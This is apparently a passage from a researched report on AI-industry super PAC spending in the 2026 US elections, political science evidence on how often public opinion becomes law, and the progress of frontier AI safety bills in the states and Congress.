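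AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026), which draws on White's own campaign-finance tracker. About $50 million of this helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. These figures combine both networks with several smaller groups, so they don't show that AI companies prefer Democrats. One Democratic primary in Manhattan accounts for much of the difference.

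### Alex Bores in New York

In 2026 Bores ran for an open House seat in New York's 12th district, which is so Democratic that the primary would effectively decide the winner. Leading the Future made him its first target. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* reports that Think Big had spent $118,350 against him by mid-January, and warns that the spending could backfire by making him stand out in a crowded field. At that time, a betting market gave Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, a 47% chance of winning and Bores 31%.

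Leading the Future criticized Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that many New York Democrats dislike for its contracts with ICE, the federal immigration agency. These attacks had little to do with model testing. Bores replied that he had quit over those contracts. Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's donors, cofounded Palantir, so the network evidently chose this criticism because it expected Democrats to be persuaded by it.

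By the primary on June 23, Leading the Future had spent about $8.1 million against Bores. Outside groups supporting him spent more than twice as much, though estimates vary. Stan puts Public First's share at about $15 million. City & State (2026) puts the total at around $18 million, including spending by a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, puts it at $19 million.

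Lasher won anyway, leading Bores 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, had backed Lasher, who campaigned on issues like housing and affordability, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI rules in Congress.

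Leading the Future therefore spent $8.1 million to replace one supporter of AI regulation with another. That was a poor return if the group wanted a friendlier vote from the district, but it could still be a good one if legislators elsewhere concluded that writing an AI bill is dangerous. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cast doubt on that deterrent effect, and there are reasons to agree. Legislators could also see that the attack had made Bores, a state legislator, nationally known and had brought him about $18 million in support. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

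The primary result doesn't show whether either side's money moved votes. Lasher was the favorite before most of the money arrived and finished first, which is what would have happened if the two campaigns had canceled each other out or if neither had any effect.

### Advertisements about something else

Leading the Future often funded ads that did not mention AI. In Texas, American Mission ran one such ad for Chris Gober, a Republican House candidate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). In Illinois's Democratic primaries, ads and fliers from AI and crypto groups only occasionally alluded to those industries and mostly promised to fight Trump, according to Fortune (2026). The same network could pay for pro-Trump and anti-Trump messages in different states.

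This makes sense if the ads have two audiences. Voters see a candidate who agrees with them about Trump, while politicians see who paid and learn what might happen to them if they support or oppose the group. An election won this way doesn't show what voters think about AI, so the winner can't claim that the district endorsed light regulation.

The ads may also avoid AI because it is unpopular. An exception in Kansas gives this a little support. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran an ad for Senator Roger Marshall that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. Marshall lost, but the group spent only $81,000, far too little to decide a statewide race.

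### November 2026

After the primaries, the two main networks mostly stayed out of close races. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, according to Sledge. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26 and still had $34 million. Leading the Future had also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog alleges broke federal disclosure rules.

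Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realized how much the public disliked AI. Another explanation is that spending on safe seats is a cheap way to gain goodwill from future members of Congress. American Mission had already spent $747,550 on Gober in a Texas primary that he won without a runoff. Such spending doesn't change who wins, but a new member will probably remember it when the donor asks for a meeting.

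Backing likely winners also raises a super PAC's win rate. Fairshake claimed a success rate of about 92% in 2026. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The win rates of AI super PACs are also best judged by separating competitive races from those with a favorite.

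Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election. It supported the Republican, Darline Graham, who lost to Annie Andrews after Andrews called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff. White's race-by-race results, published the next day, allow a rough test of the money's effect. The table leaves out safe seats and races that had not yet been called.

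| Race | Candidate helped | AI group and spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Graham (R) | Leading the Future, $4.1–4.8 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Lost |
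| North Carolina 1st district | Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Ricketts (R) | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Marshall (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Davis (D) | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
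| Colorado 8th district | Rutinel (D) | Public First, $600,000 against his opponent; Larsen's group, $977,000 in the primary | Won |

### Whether the money backfired

In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms* argues that technology companies' spending worked against them, and Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The table supports these claims less than it may seem to, because it can't show whether voters objected to the money or to the party. All six candidates helped by Leading the Future or Alliance for a Better Future lost, while three of the four helped by Public First or Guardrails Alliance won. But all six were Republicans, and seven of the eight Republicans in the table lost and both Democrats won. Party and the source of the money each predict nine of the ten results.

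A group's spending backfires only if it causes the candidate it supports to lose. Many of these Republicans would probably have lost even without any AI money, because Democrats won nearly everywhere that year.

Primaries remove the effect of party, and the crypto groups did fairly well in them. According to White, they spent $48.5 million in competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it, nearly two-thirds, backed winners. In competitive general elections, Fairshake won only one of four races. If voters had been punishing candidates for taking technology money, the groups should have struggled in both kinds of election. They also had failures that the national swing can't explain. For example, they spent $10 million against Juliana Stratton in Illinois's Democratic Senate primary, and she won by nearly 8 points.

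South Carolina is the most likely case of AI money actually backfiring, because Andrews made data centers part of her attack on Graham. Testing this would require comparing Graham's result with the results of similar Republicans who had no AI money behind them.

The losses do weaken the threat. Fairshake and its allies spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and he won. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million left, enough for two more campaigns like the one against Bores. Voters will probably think about AI less in an ordinary week of 2027 than they did in October 2026, but the companies' representatives will still be attending committee hearings.

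### The case for one set of rules

The companies behind Leading the Future have a serious argument for uniform federal rules. A developer normally releases one model to the whole country. If several states define frontier models differently and require different reports on different dates, the developer has to satisfy all of them or withhold the model from some. A large company can hire more lawyers, but a start-up with ten employees may not be able to. California could also set policy for people in Ohio, who have no vote in California. Congress is better placed than a state to weigh national security and competition with China.

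Critics doubt that uniformity is the real aim. In *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, Stan (2026) says the spending is meant to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. If Congress overrides state laws and puts little in their place, companies will face the same rules in every state because there will be few rules at all.

Both sides could accept a strong federal law, at least in principle, and Bores proposed one in February 2026. His plan would have made the original RAISE Act's reporting and testing requirements national. Leading the Future kept attacking him, which suggests that it cared at least as much about how strict the rules were as about avoiding a different set in each state. Its donors may sincerely believe that strict rules would slow useful research, but that is a different argument from the one against having fifty sets of state rules.

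Anthropic has donated to Public First, but it had also been circulating a confidential AI bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's bill, the organizations that evaluate models would not have needed a license, and the government would have had to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

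There are reasonable arguments for these choices. Few organizations can evaluate a frontier model, so licensing could leave too few evaluators, and a court can stop officials from blocking a model for political reasons. But it is hard to show that a danger is "imminent" when even the developer may not understand it until after release. A company that expects to build such models also benefits if they are hard to block, whatever its motives for writing the bill.

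Companies and campaign groups of all kinds give legislators draft bills, and most of these drafts never leak. After this one leaked, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Few voters had probably heard about this, so objections from a small number of people who understood the text seem to have been enough to make Anthropic agree to the change.

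## How often public opinion becomes law on other issues

AI policy is too new to show how often worried voters get the laws they want, but political scientists have studied this for thousands of proposals on other subjects, from defense spending to abortion. In the best-known American dataset, slightly less than half of the changes that at least 80% of middle-income people favored happened within four years. So it would not be unusual if AI safety standards, which 86% of Americans support, did not become law.

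### Moving with opinion and matching it

Responsiveness is how much policy changes when public opinion changes. Congruence is whether the law matches what a majority wants. A government can do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose voters want the government to inspect AI companies 8 times a year, and the law requires 2. After a scandal, voters want 10 and the legislature raises the requirement to 4. After another scandal, voters want 12 and the legislature raises it to 6. The law has risen each time opinion did, but it still requires 6 fewer inspections than voters want.

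Matsusaka (2025) expresses responsiveness with the equation

*Y* = *α* + *β* × *Y*\* + *e*

where *Y*\* is what constituents want, *Y* is what their legislator does, and *e* is the effect of everything else. Responsiveness is *β*, the amount by which policy moves when opinion moves by one unit. In the inspection example *β* is 1, which is perfect, and *α* is −6. Congruence depends on the distance between *Y* and *Y*\*, which never shrinks.

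Laws can also be congruent with public opinion without being responsive to it. A legislature that never passes anything, for example, still has congruent laws wherever most people are happy with things as they are. So one researcher can correctly find that policy follows opinion while another correctly finds that majorities often lose.

### How often opinion affects policy

In *The Impact of Public Opinion on Public Policy* (2003), the sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed research from major journals. Opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the cases in which researchers had looked for an effect. The effect was stronger on more salient issues, and it remained when researchers accounted for interest groups, parties and elites. Burstein found no clear change in responsiveness over time.

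The three-quarters figure is probably too high for a typical issue. It counts small effects, and researchers tend to study subjects the public already cares about, because those are the ones with polls. Burstein made this criticism himself in a 2006 article.

*Democracy's Denominator* avoids the problem by starting with hundreds of issues on the US national policy agenda between 1947 and 2000, then looking for opinion data on them. Across those issues, public opinion had little or no relationship with what the government did. Pollsters now ask about AI safety standards, so the more favorable results may apply to them. But the technical details of an AI bill, such as the size of model it covers, are closer to the issues that nobody polls.

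In *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Lax and Phillips directly compared public opinion with the law on 39 policies in all 50 US states, including policies on abortion, health care, education and law enforcement. National polls include too few people from small states to measure opinion there reliably, so they estimated how opinion varied with people's demographic characteristics and where they lived, then weighted the results to match each state's population.

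A state was much more likely to have a policy if more of its residents wanted it, but the law matched the majority's view only about half the time. An issue's salience, or how much public attention it got, was one of the largest influences on whether they matched. So were term limits and how professional the legislature was, meaning roughly how much time, pay and staff its members had.

*Democratic deficit on salient issues* re-examined the gap between state policy and majority opinion, using newer data on seven health and immigration policies. The gap remained but had shrunk somewhat, and states were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large. This is mildly encouraging for supporters of AI rules, who have large majorities in polls. It also suggests that salience affects whether legislators act to change an existing policy more than whether they know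 what people want, though the study can't separate the two.

Individual legislators match their voters more often than the law does. Matsusaka (2024) examined 32 laws in nine states. Citizens had gathered enough signatures to force a public vote on whether to keep or repeal each law, so he could compare legislators' votes with ballots cast in their districts instead of polls. Legislators agreed with the majority in their district in 66% of 4,094 votes.

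All 32 laws had already passed the legislature, so the 66% leaves out popular bills that party leaders never brought to a vote. This may partly explain why it is higher than the half that Lax and Phillips found. An AI bill could also die in committee even if most voters and most legislators supported it.

### Whether average citizens have any influence

A majority may also lose because politicians listen to other groups. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 poll questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favored a proposed change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent, whose income was higher than that of 90% of Americans. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the change happened within four years.

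The table gives their results. A higher number means policy followed a group's preferences more closely. The second column shows each group analyzed by itself, and the third shows all three analyzed together to isolate each group's own influence.

| Whose preferences | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| The affluent | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

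Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Journalists went further and reported that America was an oligarchy.

The weakness of this conclusion is that the two income groups mostly want the same things, so it's hard to tell which group's views determine policy. Their support differed by 10 percentage points or less on about 82% of the questions.

In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the majority of middle-income people and the majority of the affluent took opposite sides on only 185 of the questions. The affluent got their way on 53% of these and the middle on 47%. With 185 cases, chance alone could easily produce a difference that small. Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy* covered an early version of the paper.

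Bashir (2015) also found that the two groups won about equally often when they disagreed. When at least 80% of middle-income people favored a change, it happened 47% of the time, compared with 52% when at least 80% of affluent people did. When neither group favored a change, it happened 23% of the time. Changes with overwhelming support were therefore about twice as likely to happen as changes neither group favored, but even those with overwhelming support among the affluent failed nearly half the time.

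Bashir's statistical criticism is weaker. He created artificial data in which average citizens had substantial influence, and found that Gilens and Page's method wrongly reported almost none in more than 20% of trials. Gilens replied that Bashir had discarded about 95% of his artificial datasets and kept an unusual minority in which citizens appeared to have little influence. Gilens also said that Bashir had accidentally weakened their influence by converting the outcomes to yes or no. When Gilens removed both steps, the error occurred in less than 1% of trials. His reply doesn't affect the 47% and 52%, which come from the real data.

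Gilens also responded to the political scientist Peter Enns in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, where he defended his conclusion by arguing that the affluent were twice as likely to get the policies they strongly favored. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this result came from 5.1% of the data. If middle-income people had done as well as the affluent on those proposals, only about 20 outcomes in more than two decades would have changed. But 20 large tax or welfare laws could matter a great deal, so counting outcomes doesn't show how unequal the system is.

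Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, found a more serious problem with another of Gilens's methods. To separate the influence of rich and poor, Gilens had looked only at proposals on which their support differed by more than 10 points. This can hide the influence of the poor, as the invented numbers below show.

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of becoming law |
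|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the rich like more | 20% | 40% | 35% |
| B, which the rich like more | 60% | 80% | 45% |
| C, which the poor like more | 40% | 20% | 15% |
| D, which the poor like more | 80% | 60% | 25% |

B has 40 points more support than A in both groups, and its chance of becoming law is 10 points higher. D has the same advantages over C. If we rank all four by support among the poor, from lowest to highest, their chances are 35%, 15%, 45% and 25%, and the best straight line through them is flat. If we rank them by support among the rich, the chances are 15%, 35%, 25% and 45%, and the line rises more steeply than it does within either pair. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

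When Enns took account of which group liked each proposal more, the estimated influence of the poor in Gilens's data rose from 0.02 to 0.33, and that of the rich fell from 0.46 to 0.31. In further simulations, the two groups' opinions were so similar that the corrected method showed influence for both even when he had given all of it to one, so he doesn't conclude that they have equal influence.

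Proposals that the affluent liked more than the poor did were also more likely to become law, which could itself be influence. Enns doubts that this pattern always helps the affluent, since it applied even to proposals most of them disliked. In 1986, for example, only 17% of the affluent supported a $700 million cut in Medicare, but that was more than the 6% of the poor who did. When most of the affluent favored a proposal, its better chance of becoming law seems more likely to have been an advantage to them.

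Enns learns more by treating the public as one group and comparing it with organized interests, whose positions differ more from the public's. He finds that both matter. He estimates that giving a very unpopular proposal the highest level of public support in the data, with interest groups' positions unchanged, would raise its chance of becoming law from 5% to about 54%. Moving business groups from the strongest opposition to the strongest support would raise it from 5% to about 36%. The difference between the two effects is not statistically significant, so business and the public may have about equal influence.

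These findings don't measure the influence of billionaires. A family at Gilens's "affluent" level earned about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. The investors who gave $25 million each to Leading the Future are a different group, and these opinion surveys include too few people like them to study.

Schakel found similar inequality in the Netherlands, Mathisen in Norway, and Lupu and Castro in Spain. If these results held up, campaign money could not be the main cause of the inequality, because private donations play a much smaller part in Dutch and Norwegian elections than in American ones. But Enns points out that Schakel and Mathisen also looked only at proposals on which income groups differed. Lupu and Castro used the size of the difference as a variable, which he argues can be just as misleading. In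 other research he cites, policy sometimes matched the preferences of middle-income people best.

For AI, Enns's comparison of the public with business groups is probably a better guide than comparisons of middle- and high-income people. When 86% of people support safety standards, most of the richest tenth almost certainly do too, but some business groups oppose strict standards.

### The public as a thermostat

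Public opinion also reacts to what government does. In *The Public as Thermostat* (1995), Christopher Wlezien described this with a simple equation:

*R* = *P*\* − *P*

*P*\* is the amount of policy people want, *P* is the amount they have, and *R* is how much more they want. If *R* is negative, they want less. A thermostat works the same way, running the heat only while the room is colder than the chosen temperature.

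Politicians complete the feedback loop if they respond to *R*, the gap between the policy voters want and the current policy. Suppose voters want AI rules with a strictness of 60 out of 100, and the current rules are at 20, so *R* is 40. If legislators close a quarter of the gap each year, strictness rises to 30 in the first year and 37.5 in the second, while *R* falls to 30 and then 22.5. Voters still want a strictness of 60, but a pollster who asked whether the country needed *more* regulation would find demand falling.

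In the early 1980s, many Americans wanted more defense spending. The government spent more, and within a few years far fewer people wanted a further increase. Supporters of AI regulation therefore need not be alarmed if demand for it falls after a strong law passes, though a fall without any new law would be a worse sign for them.

The model requires people to notice what government does. If strictness rises from 20 to 37.5 and nobody hears about it, voters keep demanding 40 points more. Legislators who acted face the same pressure and get no credit, which makes further action less attractive. Polls also become a poorer guide for politicians, since demand would look the same however much they did.

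Soroka and Wlezien, in *Degrees of Democracy*, applied the model to public spending in the United States, Britain and Canada. They found that the public reacts less clearly where several levels of government share responsibility, because people can't easily tell who has done what. American AI policy has the same problem, since a voter would have to keep track of state laws, federal orders and companies' voluntary promises.

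Spending is also easy to measure because the budget goes up or down. The strictness of AI rules has no equivalent measure, and few voters could say whether their state already requires independent testing of frontier models. They are more likely to notice whether their child's chatbot asks for proof of age. The thermostat should therefore work better for visible consumer rules than for measures against catastrophic risk.

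*P*\* can also rise as models improve, because people may want stricter rules for a model that can hack computers than for one that writes poems. If it rises faster than *P*, demand for regulation will grow even while legislators are passing laws. AP-NORC's question about whether AI is developing too fast is roughly a thermostat question, but more people answering "too fast" could mean either that government had done less or that companies had done more.

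### Background checks for gun buyers

Background checks on private gun sales show that a policy can have overwhelming public support without becoming federal law. Since the Brady Act of 1993, licensed dealers in the United States have had to check whether a buyer is legally allowed to own a gun. Federal law doesn't require this of unlicensed private sellers, including many who advertise online or at gun shows. In polls over the past decade or more, close to nine in ten Americans have wanted checks on these sales too.

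| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Checks on sales at gun shows and online | Senate voted 54–46 in favor, six votes short of the 60 needed |
| 2019 | Checks on nearly all sales | Passed the House 240–190; no Senate vote |
| 2021 | Checks on nearly all sales | Passed the House 227–203; no Senate vote |
| 2022 | Longer checks on buyers under 21, and other measures | Passed the Senate 65–33 and the House 234–193; became law |

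The 2013 vote came four months after a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The 2022 law, the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, passed a month after the murder of 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. It gave officials more time to search the juvenile and mental health records of buyers under 21, clarified which sellers need a license, and paid for state crisis programs. It did not require checks on private sales in general, so federal policy is closer to majority opinion but still doesn't match it.

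State laws also respond to public opinion but often differ from what the majority wants. Polls suggest that most people in every state support background checks on private gun sales, but only about 20 states require checks on even some of these sales. These are mostly states where voters are more liberal on guns, so policy does follow differences in opinion between states.

One reason for the failures is that a minority cares intensely about gun rights. Pew found in 2013 that about a quarter of people who put gun rights first had given money to an organization active on gun policy, compared with about one in twenty of those who put gun control first. A senator from a rural state could expect to hear from gun rights supporters at every election. Of the 15 Republican senators who voted for the 2022 gun law, only two were running for reelection that November.

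The Senate's 60-vote threshold mattered too, since 54 senators supported the 2013 proposal. But even if the Senate had passed it, the House's Republican leaders would probably not have held a vote on it.

The 2016 ballot results in Maine and Nevada suggest that some of the nine-in-ten support may also have been weak. Part of the gap between opinion and law may therefore exist because people readily agree with pollsters.

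### What carries over to AI

AI bills face the same Senate threshold. In 2022, Democrats needed ten Republican votes and got them by leaving out the most popular proposal. In 2027 they will hold 56 seats and need only four, but they may have to make a similar concession. For example, an AI bill might keep a duty to report serious incidents but lose the power to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

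A shocking event could help an AI bill pass, but the history of gun control is discouraging. Despite the shock of the Sandy Hook school shooting, Congress passed no major gun law for nine years. It acted in 2022 partly because there had been another massacre and partly because negotiators settled for less. Supporters of gun control could also try again after each shooting, whereas people worried about catastrophic AI risk can't count on a series of disasters, because the first might be too large to recover from. Smaller accidents may give legislators earlier chances.

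The intense minority of opponents in the gun debate is the part of the comparison that applies least to AI. Gun owners live in every congressional district, and many see a new background check as an attack on something they own and value. A rule that made OpenAI test its models would take nothing comparable from ordinary voters. Leading the Future's ads were often about Trump instead of AI. If millions of voters had been angry about model testing, the group would have had a reason to appeal to them directly.

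Most voters who feel strongly about AI want it restricted, and many of them are fighting data centers. They could punish a politician for approving a site, but they are less likely to do so over a weak testing rule. Organized companies can still obstruct testing rules without strong voter support.

A bipartisan bill has more room to pass on AI than on gun control because many voters still side with neither party on AI. A Republican who supports gun control risks losing a primary. If opposing AI rules also becomes part of being a Republican, the same 86% support in a poll will do much less to win votes in the Senate.

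## What became of AI legislation in the United States, Britain and the European Union

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, and Britain still had no AI bill, although Labour had promised binding rules before it won the 2024 election. California, New York and Illinois had each passed a frontier law, and the EU had adopted one in 2024. Polls found majorities for stricter rules in all these places, so public opinion does little to explain why only some of them passed laws.

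### The moratorium on state AI laws

In 2025 Congress came close to stopping states from regulating AI. In May the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Opponents of the ban outnumbered supporters by about three to one in a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. But the ban took up little space in a bill of around a thousand pages, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, said afterward that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was in it.

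Republicans put the ban in a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by simple majority, without a filibuster. Such a bill may contain only budget measures, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed with him to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws protecting children and artists. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn abandoned the deal less than a day after announcing it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

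The vote makes opposition look stronger than it was. Cruz voted to remove the ban he had written. Once the deal collapsed, he no longer had a majority, and his allies had nothing to gain from voting on the record for an unpopular policy that was going to lose anyway. A day earlier, the editor of Transformer had lamented that the AI safety movement lost every major policy fight.

Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general also opposed the ban, since it would have taken power away from them, and asked Congress to drop it. The public and these officials only needed Congress to leave the law as it was, which is much easier to achieve than a new statute.

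### An executive order instead

After the Senate removed a proposed ban on state AI laws, the White House tried again through a defense bill, according to Trahan (2026) in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*. That attempt also failed, so Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, blames Republicans for the whole effort, but 52 of the 99 senators who voted to remove the ban were Republicans.

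Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025. It created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband money. The order also called for a single federal framework to replace state rules, except those that protect children.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade judges that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law, and the second argument is hard to make because Congress has passed hardly any laws on AI. The order could still discourage state legislators who don't want a lawsuit or can't afford to lose the money. It didn't deter the Illinois House of Representatives, which voted unanimously for a frontier AI bill less than six months later.

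### California's two attempts

In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the first big American bill on catastrophic risk from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to test whether a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, to be able to shut it down, and to hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

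Polls on SB 1047 gave opposite results. In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found that Californians favored the bill by 59% to 20%. A poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% in favor and 46% against. The Chamber's question described a new agency of state bureaucrats, fines of tens of millions of dollars for small start-ups, and companies leaving California. Start-ups that had not spent $100 million on a model had little to fear from the bill, so the question was misleading. But voters would have heard much the same claims in a real campaign, so support for the bill might well have shrunk.

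Both chambers passed SB 1047 by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored how risky a model's use was. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress from California, including Nancy Pelosi, had opposed the bill.

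A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's yearly audits, shutdown requirement and rule against releasing dangerous models.

SB 53 also applies mainly to the largest models, so Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047 can't be the full reason for the veto. However, a badly chosen size limit matters less when the law requires only reports, since a misclassified company loses little. Experts Newsom consulted after the veto recommended this sort of transparency, and Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

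A rise in public concern doesn't explain the change either. Pew's measure of concern hardly moved between 2024 and 2025, and Gallup's was flat. Wiener's second bill became law because it required much less of companies.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, by 58 votes to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Supporters cited a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed it. The bill barred developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

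New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterward. This lets the governor rewrite a popular bill without vetoing it, in negotiations that few voters see. In December 2025 Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn the RAISE Act into something like SB 53, and summed up the result as "Hochul guts the RAISE Act". The final agreement dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

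The lopsided votes protected the bill less than one might expect. Legislators had enough votes to override a veto, but they would have had to fight a governor of their own party, and if they gave in, the state would still have a law called the RAISE Act. Any voters who had heard about the bill would probably see that as a success. New York still gained a duty to report serious incidents and an office to oversee developers, which it would not have had if Hochul had vetoed the bill.

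Illinois went further by requiring annual independent audits. Its House passed SB 315 unanimously in May 2026 (Varona, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law covers incidents in which a model contributes to mass casualties or property damage by helping with weapons, carrying out an attack by itself, or escaping its developer's control (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). Developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and pay the auditor to check that they follow it.

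The auditor compares what a company does with the company's own framework, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans supported *independent* safety standards, but the three state laws mostly require companies to write their own standards, publish them and keep to them. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, defends this approach as the right place to start because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The institute's support for mandatory transparency suggests that at least this much regulation could appeal to some Republicans.

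The Illinois requirements are also not in force yet. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If Congress overrides state laws in 2027, companies may never have to undergo an Illinois audit.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to a national standard. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork of state rules, and companies use the same description as their main argument for preemption. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm that advises companies on such rules, considers the laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since developers release the same models everywhere. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI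 market. A company is unlikely to give up that much business to avoid publishing a safety plan.

Trahan argues that SB 53 has done California no harm, because many of the world's top AI companies are still there. They are, but that doesn't prove much, because the law had been in force for only 11 months when she wrote, complying costs a large company very little, and moving to Texas would not exempt a developer that still sold its models in California.

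Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship in all three states. Party control therefore seems to matter more than voters' opinions on AI, which differ much less between states. But the Illinois House passed its bill unanimously, with Republican support, so a Democratic majority may be needed mainly to get such a bill onto the agenda.

### Two very different bills in Congress

Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate by September 2026, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow. Of these, the FRONTIER Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act matter most for catastrophic risk.

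The FRONTIER Act came out of talks between Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft they released in June, which a safety group criticized for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. He drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

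Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would mainly require risk-management plans, independent audits, and reports of serious incidents, with the most duties for the largest developers. The bill would also set uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws for ten years without replacing them, so a Republican bill requiring audits was a considerable change within one year.

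The bill was still far from becoming law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. That same week, the House passed a bill on data centers and electricity costs. It would require state utility regulators to *consider* making data centers pay the full cost of the new power they need, but regulators could decide against it. House members could go home to campaign having voted on the AI issue their constituents complained about most, without forcing anyone to do much.

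In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much more drastic bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, objects that the list of traits would cover existing models. This is a serious objection because a ban on existing models, unlike a ban on systems that don't exist yet, would take away products that many people use every day.

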